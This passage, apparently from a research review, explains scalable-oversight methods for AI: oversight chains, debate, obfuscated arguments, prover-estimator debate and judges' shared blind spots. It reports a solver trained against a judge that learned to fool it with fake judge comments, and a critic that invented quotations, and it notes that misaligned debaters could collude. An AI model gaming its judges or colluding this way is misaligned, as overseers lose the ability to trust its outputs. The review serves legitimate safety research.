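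That is a real improvement, although the labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The test also provides little evidence about shared errors, because people planted the flaws, and recursive reward modelling depends on the critic finding flaws in AI-written work. With help, labellers criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without it. But nobody had a full list of the flaws in those summaries, so there was no way to count the ones that both the model and the labellers missed.

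The same model wrote those summaries and the criticisms. Saunders and colleagues trained it on both tasks together so that it could detect any mistake when criticising that it could detect when writing. By the same reasoning, it probably can't detect mistakes when criticising that it can't detect when writing. Their measurements also suggested that the model could sometimes detect that an answer was poor without naming the flaw, and they found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

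### Multiplying the odds across levels

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a whole chain of supervision might work. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They call this *nested scalable oversight* and treat each step as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it.

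They rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. Suppose a guard has a 600-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability, but must supervise a system 1,000 points more capable than itself. If it supervises that system directly, the opponent leads by 400 points and the guard wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into five steps, each guard supervises a system only 200 points more capable, so it leads by 400 and wins 91% of the time. The chance that all five guards win is 0.91⁵, or about 62%.

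Their estimates from actual games between AI models were lower. For a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, the chain succeeded this often:

| Game | Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

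The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random would get 50%.

Engels and colleagues played only single steps and multiplied the win rates to get the result for a chain. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. In the example above, five steps at 91% each could all succeed from 55% to 91% of the time, depending on how their failures overlap.

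By the chain rule, multiplying the win rates would still be exact if each rate were measured on guards that had come through the earlier steps. But the experiments used ordinary models as guards. In a real chain, the first guard would have helped to train the second, which might lose more often if it had inherited a blind spot. The games also end in a win or a loss, so the calculation leaves out cases where a guard wins but still passes on a small bias.

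### Do the proposed remedies work on shared errors?

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes at one level would lead to larger ones at the next. They suggested using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If the mistakes stayed within bounds, one could argue that the whole chain was safe much as in a proof by induction, using the trustworthiness of each system to support that of the next.

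*Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies John von Neumann's design for building reliable machines from unreliable parts to chains of small language models. Every few steps, several checkers examine the work and a majority vote corrects it. This can keep the error rate within bounds for a chain of any length, as long as the vote is wrong less often than the work it corrects.

Suppose each stretch of work introduces an error 10% of the time, and three checkers then vote on whether there is one. If each checker independently misses 10% of errors, the majority misses 2.8%, and the checkers can catch what is left at the next vote. The chance that an error remains after any vote stays near 0.3%, however long the chain is. But if the checkers have all inherited an inability to detect 5% of errors, later votes don't remove those errors. They accumulate, and after 20 stretches the chance that at least one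 remains is nearly 10%.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models, a type of AI judge, made it harder for a system to exploit their errors. Groups of models pretrained separately did better than groups that differed only in their final training. Neither kind of group fully prevented the exploitation, because some errors were common to every model in the group.

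*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several models judged a system's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the judges' scores kept rising. The scores were smoother than with one judge, which could make the training seem to be going better than it was.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this by splitting the judges' errors into a shared part and a part that varies between judges. Averaging the scores cancels the varying part but leaves the shared part. A shared error is harmless if it raises the score of every answer to a question equally, since the ranking stays the same. It is harmful if it favours some answers over others, because a system in training can learn to produce the favoured answers.

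Agents that search for mistakes have the same weakness if their training never rewarded them for finding the kind of mistake in question. The hospital's helpers could search for a long time without asking about pounds. Amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which the way the claim is split keeps anyone from locating the error.

Remedies for shared errors need information from outside the chain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that stacking judges adds no information if each judge sees only the previous one's output. The result no longer applies if the judges also receive something else, such as a record of the sources the first model retrieved. In book summarisation, that could mean giving people at every level access to the book. This would have exposed the false marriage proposal only if someone had looked up the passage.

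Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a proposed split by its real-world results. The hospital could do this safely by running the finished program on old cases from every clinic, with weights that someone has verified. This is much harder for a powerful AI system because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely deploy a system that might cause serious harm just to find out whether the helpers were right to approve it.

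## Using debate to find the faulty part

A person with AI helpers still has to decide which parts of a large argument to examine. In debate, an opponent makes that choice and has an incentive to pick the weakest part, since exposing it wins.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original rules. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems on the result. The two may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

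### How one path can stand for the whole argument

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test a single number but doesn't want to test a hundred, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
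|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to notice that 99 is 9 × 11. For a billion numbers, the same game would take about 30 rounds.

If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its two halves must be wrong too, so Bob can always follow the error down to a number the judge can test. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct counts all the way down, and Bob loses whichever path he chooses. The judge sees one path through the tree of subclaims, but the result depends on the whole tree because Bob could have chosen any other path.

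This works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. If he had a 90% chance of picking correctly in each of 30 rounds, he would reach the error only about 4% of the time. If he guessed in every round, he would reach it about once in a billion games.

Irving and colleagues want the two sides to be equally strong, since a stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. The easy way to do this is to have one model play both sides, but then Alice and Bob probably share blind spots, and Bob won't attack a mistake that neither can see.

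"AI Safety via Debate" reports a very small experiment in which a weak image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The lies that still worked were mostly about eights and nines, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where a 9 would have had ink. The experiment showed a dishonest debater finding a weakness in the judge, but it didn't test errors shared by the debaters, because the honest one always had the right answer.

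### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people on physics questions. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but not which step contained the error. They say they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, but they give no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

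Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number with two prime factors. The honest debater argues that it has smaller factors because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. Such a test needn't reveal any factor. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so we know 91 isn't prime without having found its factors, 7 and 13.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, which in a slightly tidied form are:

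- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

Together these two claims would imply that RSA-2048 is prime. One must be false, because the smaller factor has to be in one range or the other. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which claim was false, repeating the game would reveal the factor. No known method can find it efficiently on an ordinary computer, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes in its more formal version of the example.

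Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone. A judge can learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind a primality test, so failing to find an error means little when the search requires factoring and a lot when it requires checking the proof. They worry more about arguments that look like honest ones, and they use formal logic to show how to build such arguments.

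Write "A ⇒ F" for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks some unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false. Two more such statements, B and C, turn the two claims into four:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two together imply A, and the last two imply A ⇒ F, so all four would establish F. Which one is false depends on facts that neither debater knows:

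| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a 75% chance of being true. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 32% chance that they are all true, but the real chance is zero. The debater can split every claim again in the same way. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and multiplying their probabilities still gives 37%.

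The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is false. After enough rounds, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has assumed enough false ones to support almost anything.

### Why spot checks don't help

If a judge checks 1,000 of the million claims at random, the chance of finding the false one is 0.1%. An honest argument of the same size would also pass, so passing is almost no evidence that the argument is honest.

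The debaters' statements don't show the judge which arguments are bad either. The honest debater can only say that a bad argument has an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a good one. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments about physics for comparison, and had around 30 subclaims before they had drawn half of each. The largest disagreement between the two sides at the ends of the branches was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

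Random checks are useful when an argument fails only if many of its parts are wrong. If at least 1% of the claims had to be false for the conclusion to fail, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Random checks also work when the argument is short enough for the judge to check nearly all of it, but in that case the judge has little need for a debate.

Before this, researchers had hoped that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write out. The mathematical results behind that hope assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, for a search to find any flaw. Iterated amplification is vulnerable for a similar reason, since splitting a question may produce subquestions that the model can't answer.

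*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict from the full argument. It presents prover-estimator debate, a newer set of rules designed to avoid such arguments, as a promising solution.

### Answers that depend on each other

Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several simpler problems. One arises when the debaters give probabilities. Suppose the dishonest debater rests a case on two claims, A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but not which. The honest debater can correctly give each a 50% chance of being true, but those probabilities don't show that A and B can't both be true. Anyone who treats the claims as independent will put the chance that both are true at 25%.

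Their rule makes debaters apply the chain rule described earlier. When one debater asks a series of questions, both sides must answer each one assuming that the asker's earlier answers are right. The honest debater then gives A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true, and the product is correctly zero.

In the four-claim argument, the honest debater would give the four claims probabilities of 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, in that order. These probabilities are consistent, but they don't defeat the obfuscated argument. The honest debater gives the last claim 0% only because F is false, and F is what the debaters disagree about. The judge still can't see that the first three claims rule out the fourth.

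Debates about probabilities also need a different scoring method. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score each debater by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. When the claim is false, the honest debater gave that outcome 200 times as much probability as the dishonest debater did, which more than makes up for the small losses when it is true.

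Another remedy deals with statements that are each true but mislead together. The honest debater normally has to attack one of the opponent's claims, which doesn't work if they are all true. So every round also includes the question of which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round, and the honest debater can argue about that instead. In the hospital's case, Bob could accept all five subclaims and use this extra question to point out that none of them covers kidney function. This serves the same purpose as a side-claim, but it helps only if Bob thinks of kidneys.

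### Debates between AI models

Many early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate between people helped judges in this situation, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success in raising a judge's accuracy by training the debaters.

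The results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) is the main early test of this setting. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate without hidden information did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

The hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about shared errors. One debater argued for the right answer and had the text that supported it, so that debater wasn't missing anything important. Without a hidden text, the debaters have to find flaws by reasoning, but the 2024 study measured the judge's accuracy, not how often the judge and debaters missed the same flaw.

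Recent work has trained stronger models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve competition mathematics problems and a weaker one judge whether each answer was right. When they trained the solver on the judge's verdicts alone, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. By 60% of the way through training, it used tricks like these in almost every answer.

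They then added a critic, using the same model as the solver, and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because on most real tasks nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

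The critic learned to fool the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment on easier problems, where the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their own account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that misaligned models could collude.

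It is unclear how much the competition between the two sides contributes. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no further measurable gain, but the main test had only 28 questions and could have missed a small gain.

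These experiments test only part of the original idea, whether criticism helps a judge. The critic objects to a complete solution, and the debate doesn't narrow to one small subclaim. Arcadia Alignment leaves that narrowing for later work. The experiments also don't measure shared errors, even though the solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' work are the same model. Errors that both sides miss could be one reason debate stopped short of 77.3%, but the researchers don't know the cause.

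### Do the critic and the judge miss the same things?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence on this from debates with a judge. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the stronger model of each pair as solver and critic and the weaker one as judge. Debate clearly helped three of the pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

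In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing from the critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge had verified the solution in 67–82% of those reached without a critic and 16–31% of those reached with one. A judge that stops checking will repeat the critic's mistakes, including ones it would not have made alone.

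A follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), shows how the judge does when the critic is wrong. For the stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The gap may come from errors the two models share, but it may also arise because the critic is more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge might have got wrong anyway. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same questions with and without the critic would help to separate these explanations. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, and the researchers had planned but not run a test with different families.

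Some researchers also use "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models try to agree on an answer, with no judge. Shared errors are easier to see in these discussions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared groups of three models that discussed a question with groups whose members only reconsidered their own answers. Discussion increased how often all three agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions and attributed 65 to models reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. These models weren't rewarded for proving each other wrong, so the results don't directly apply to debates with a judge.

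### When the judges share a belief

Human judges can also share a blind spot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 judgements by people on little-known topics in science and technology. They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a narrower question.

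Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, did not help. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

This is a fairly direct test of whether debate can correct a mistake that many judges share. It doesn't test this for mistakes the debaters share, because one of them was always assigned the correct side.

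Some false impressions may be much harder to correct. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about four mystery stories. They were right 72% of the time on one story but only 29% on another. Adding more judges wouldn't help with the second story. A debater trying to win has a reason to look for such cases, and Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots.

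Carro and colleagues also tested panels. Among human judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain, even with more members. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, lone judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than lone judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even though those who were right had started out more confident. On panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

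## Debate rules that allow for uncertainty and mistaken judges

In the debates described so far, an honest opponent has to point to a false subclaim, which may be impossible if the argument is obfuscated. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent only has to give reasonable probabilities for the subclaims, and the debater who made the claim has to find an error in them. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the rules in June 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and issued a corrected version with three more authors in July 2026.

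### One round of betting

Alice, the *prover*, answers a question and defends her answer. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then goes like this:

1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, using a combination rule that both sides accept.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
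4. The combination rule turns this into a new probability for the current claim. Alice gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if she bet in the right direction, and loses it if she bet in the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim.

In the last round, the judge answers the question directly, and that answer replaces Bob's new probability. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

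Suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and it counts as true if more than half of 12 trials are sound and show the effect. Eight trials meet both conditions, so the claim is true. Bob has given it a 30% probability, and Alice bets that this is too low.

If Bob gives the right probabilities for the trials, the new probability for the claim is 100%, and Alice gains 0.7. To stay at 30%, he needs a distribution in which the majority fails 70% of the time. That requires at least two of the eight good trials to fail, so his errors are smallest if exactly two, chosen at random, fail 70% of the time. Each good trial then gets 82.5% instead of the correct 100%. Alice gains nothing in this round, but she picks one of those trials and bets that 82.5% is too low. If the judge can assess the trial directly, she gains 0.175.

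Bob could also lower the claim to 0%, which would make Alice lose 0.3. But then he would have to be wrong by at least 25 points about one of the trials, and later rounds are worth much more than earlier ones. In the June 2025 version, if the rules tolerate errors of 10 points in Bob's probabilities, the stakes rise 80-fold each round, so one later win outweighs everything Alice lost before it. She also gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability, so she benefits from honesty even when Bob agrees with her from the start.

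Suppose Alice is dishonest and uses the four-claim argument from the previous section, in which exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Bob is certain that exactly one claim is false and gives each a 25% chance of being that one. Each claim therefore has a 75% chance of being true, but the chance that all four are true is zero, so Alice's conclusion gets 0%. If she picks a claim and bets that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she bets that 75% is too high. She could expect to profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the error is.

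### How stable an argument has to be

An honest Alice can have trouble answering an argument of the same form. If her true claim needs a million subclaims to be true, Bob can call it false by supposing that exactly one of them is false and that nobody knows which. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only one in a million, so Alice has almost nothing to gain by betting against him on any one of them.

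The rules therefore protect an honest Alice only if her argument has *stability*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can change the verdict only slightly. An argument's stability value, ρ, is the smallest number for which this always holds:

P(verdict is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε, if no subclaim is wrong with probability above ε

A low value means a stable argument. For the 12 trials, the value is 4. If each of the eight good trials is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong judgements among them is at most 8ε. A wrong verdict requires at least two of these wrong judgements, so its probability is at most 4ε. Bob's distribution with random pairs of failures reaches this limit.

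For any vote that comes out in favour, the value is the number of parts in favour divided by the number that would have to fail to overturn the result:

| Claim | Parts in favour | Failures needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 12 trials | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| More than half of 12 trials | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| More than half of 12 trials | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| More than half of 99 papers | 50 | 1 | 50 |
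| All five of the hospital's subclaims | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A large vote with two thirds in favour also has a value of about 4, however many parts it has. If a claim requires all q of its parts to be true, and they are, the value is q. If some of the parts are false, the value is only 1, because the verdict would become true only if all the false parts changed at once. It is therefore much easier to give a stable argument that a list contains a mistake than one that everything on it is right.

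The definition limits each subclaim's marginal probability of error and leaves the joint distribution open, so the inequality has to hold for any correlation between the errors. With a 5% error rate for every part, the verdicts in two of these examples would be wrong this often:

| How the errors occur | Majority, 8 of 12 in favour | All five must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.8% | 22.6% |
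| All at the same time | 5% | 5% |
| In the worst possible pattern | 20% | 25% |

The majority is least reliable when two good trials fail together 20% of the time. The five subclaims are least reliable as a set when their errors never coincide, which gives the lower Fréchet bound from earlier. Someone who knew only that each part is 95% reliable would have to allow for the worst case, shown in the bottom row.

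### What the theorems guarantee, and the price

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove *completeness* and *soundness* for these rules. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can find a stable split into subclaims whose answers she knows. Soundness means that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw in it.

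A true claim supported only by unstable arguments therefore loses. The rules can't distinguish it from a false claim with the same kind of argument, so they reject both. This makes the rules less useful, but it doesn't make them accept false claims.

The soundness proof has to show that a good enough Bob exists. It starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some simple bet based on Alice's own judgement wins more than a small amount δ against him, the proof shifts his probabilities in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this until no such bet remains. The number of corrections is limited, so the final Bob isn't much more complex than Alice.

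Nobody can build Bob this way, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds him. Bob must also be able to consult Alice's strategy as he works. That is a reasonable assumption when one model plays both sides, but the proof gives no protection against an Alice much more capable than Bob.

In the June 2025 proof, Bob's size grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims in a split, in proportion to 2^(2q)/δ². The factor 2^(2q) is about a thousand for five subclaims and about a trillion for 20. The proof treats q as a constant, but it can be very large. For an argument whose length grows with the fourth power of the question's length, and an error tolerance of 10%, the 2025 formula allows more than 160 million subclaims per split, leaving aside unknown constant factors. The theorem is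 a useful guide to which kinds of rules can work, but no one could run its construction.

The difference in score between honest and dishonest play is also small. In the 2025 version, the maximum score in the final round is 1, but an honest Alice is guaranteed only about 1/n, where n is the length of the question in bits. For a question of 1,000 bits and a tolerance of 10%, she scores at least 0.0009. An Alice who answers correctly 60% of the time scores at most 0.0006 plus an error term, which has to be well below 0.0003 for the two to be distinguishable in training. Reducing that term by a factor of ten requires Bob to be a hundred times larger.

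Soundness also depends on the order of play, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy only after Alice has chosen hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's. If neither side can gain more than a small tolerance by changing its strategy, the 2025 theorem puts Alice's error rate below four times that tolerance, so a tolerance of 5% could still leave her wrong on nearly a fifth of questions. This bound is an average over questions, so the judge can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

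### The mistake in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became authors of the revision.

The old definition required Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim to be within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier subclaims had turned out to be. Under that condition, the theorem required the verdict to be within ε/2 of the truth, so that errors would halve at each level.

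Suppose 12 trials all support the claim, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that all 12 are wrong together. He gives each trial a 90% chance of being right, so he is off by only ten points on each. But if the first trial is wrong, he gives the second no chance of being right, which is off by 100 points. The old definition excluded this distribution, so the argument counted as stable regardless of what would happen if the trials failed together.

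The debate rules did not exclude it, though. The old completeness proof covered Bob's errors only along the one sequence of answers that came up in the debate, and assumed they were equally small along every other sequence. Bob could be nearly right about the answers that usually came up and completely wrong about the rest.

The corrected definition includes the case in which all 12 trials fail together, which the original excluded by assuming, in effect, that the errors had no shared cause. Bob is then off by ten points on every trial and on the verdict. The same distribution is possible for any argument that could be overturned, so a stability value can never be below 1. Errors cannot shrink by half at each level unless something restricts the correlation between them.

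### Stability from independent evidence

The June 2025 version also included a section, removed in the revision, on a way to make any argument stable. The method adapts von Neumann's use of majority votes to correct errors.

For each question the judge has to answer, Alice supplies many pieces of independent evidence, and the judge answers a question about each piece. A majority vote over these answers replaces the single judgement. The theorem requires each answer to be right with high probability *given the other answers*, so a mistake about one piece must not make mistakes about the others much more likely.

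The evidence needed multiplies at each level, because the votes at one level feed into votes at the next. If each vote needs 20 pieces of evidence, an argument with two levels needs 400 pieces for every original question, and one with three levels needs 8,000. Few real questions have that many independent sources. For example, the commission on Iraq's weapons found only a few people behind the claim about mobile factories.

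Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warned that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", where the oracle stands for the human judge. The judge assesses how good each piece of evidence looks, so if every piece contains the same hidden flaw, the judge will approve them all, just as they would approve good independent evidence. Checking independence requires knowing how the evidence came about, for instance by tracing each piece to its origin. The researchers left open how to do this in general.

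*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates that a shared blind spot affects the vote in the same way as it affected the panel of nine checkers earlier. The old definition required the vote to be wrong less than 5% of the time. A vote among nine pieces of evidence that are each wrong 10% of the time easily meets that limit if their errors are independent, but not if one blind spot causes all the errors.

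The post adds that the same blind spot could affect the evidence in several parts of the argument, particularly if a single model produced all of it. The votes would then fail together too, and the votes at the next level would have no reliable basis. The post acknowledges that the theorem is correct under its assumptions, but a dishonest Alice would choose the evidence.

Majority votes are still useful under the corrected definition, which doesn't require independence. The 12 trials have a value of 4 or less whenever at least eight are in favour, no matter how their errors are correlated. But this only limits how much errors in the trials' probabilities can distort the verdict, and doesn't show that the combination rule is right. If all eight good-looking trials used the same faulty blood pressure monitor, "more than half the trials are sound" is false, but a judge who doesn't know about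 the monitor will say it is true.

### Letting chance pick the subclaim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four authors with the revision, sets out simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Bob doesn't give probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then works out the stability value of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until it reaches a question that the judge can answer.

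Bob weights the random choice of subclaim so that any set of errors that could overturn the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum equals the stability value. When Alice says that eight of 12 trials are good, each of the eight gets a weight of ½, and the total is 4. If her claim is false, at least two of the eight must be bad, so a random pick from the eight has at least a one in four chance of being bad.

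Bob doesn't need to know which trial is bad or even suspect one. This avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, because he no longer has to search for the flaw.

The chances multiply across levels. With a value of 4 and three levels, Bob catches a false claim on average at least once in 64 debates, and he has a 95% chance of catching it at least once in about 190 debates. If every level has 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgements. But if all 99 had to be true at every level, the value would be 99 and Bob's chance in a single debate would be one in 970,299, so the method would save nothing over checking everything.

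Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob has to adapt to Alice. They expect this to make training easier but haven't tested it.

They also prove that no other rules can do much better in general. If there are d levels, each with a stability value of ρ or more, any method must ask the judge on the order of ρ^d questions. The proof assumes that the method can see the judge's answers but not how the judge reaches them. All earlier theory of debate makes the same assumption, so doing much better would require new information about how judges think or how the answers relate to each other.

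The limit also assumes that the final questions are all different. Li and colleagues give the example of a conjunction whose parts all come down to the same question, so one answer settles them all. In the hospital example, the fact that several subclaims depend on the unit of weight is dangerous only while nobody knows about it. If it were known in advance, checking those subclaims would take less work, because one look at the scales would count for all of them.

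Both sets of rules work only if the combination rule is sound from the start. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the main claim, and that people can easily verify this for each split. If Alice splits "the calculator is safe" into the hospital's five subclaims, and the judge accepts the split without noticing that none of them covers kidney function, neither betting nor random sampling will reveal the omission.

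### When the judge is wrong

The theorems treat the judge's answers as the truth. If the judge makes mistakes, stability limits how far the errors spread, but the limit weakens with each level. With a stability value of 4, the error rate can grow up to fourfold per level, or 64-fold over three levels. A judge who has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on each final question could then give the wrong verdict on the main claim up to 6.4% of the time. If that chance is 1%, the verdict could be wrong up to 64% of the time.

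A systematic mistake can overturn the top claim of an argument by affecting very few questions. Suppose an argument has three levels, with 12 subclaims at each split, and every true claim has eight true subclaims. Overturning the top claim takes two wrong subclaims, each of which takes two wrong subclaims of its own, and so on. Eight wrong answers out of 1,728 final questions, or 0.5%, are enough if they are in the right places. If all 12 subclaims of every true claim were true, it would take 216 wrong answers.

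Human judges make systematic mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can cause these mistakes when people check the work of more capable AI models. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob reject some of the judge's answers.

It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that rejects at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the judge answers one of those questions, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

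If Alice can still win, her argument would survive any set of mistakes of that size, including the judge's real ones. Irving states that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists. The result is less clear for realistic debaters, who could only use rejection rules simple enough to compute.

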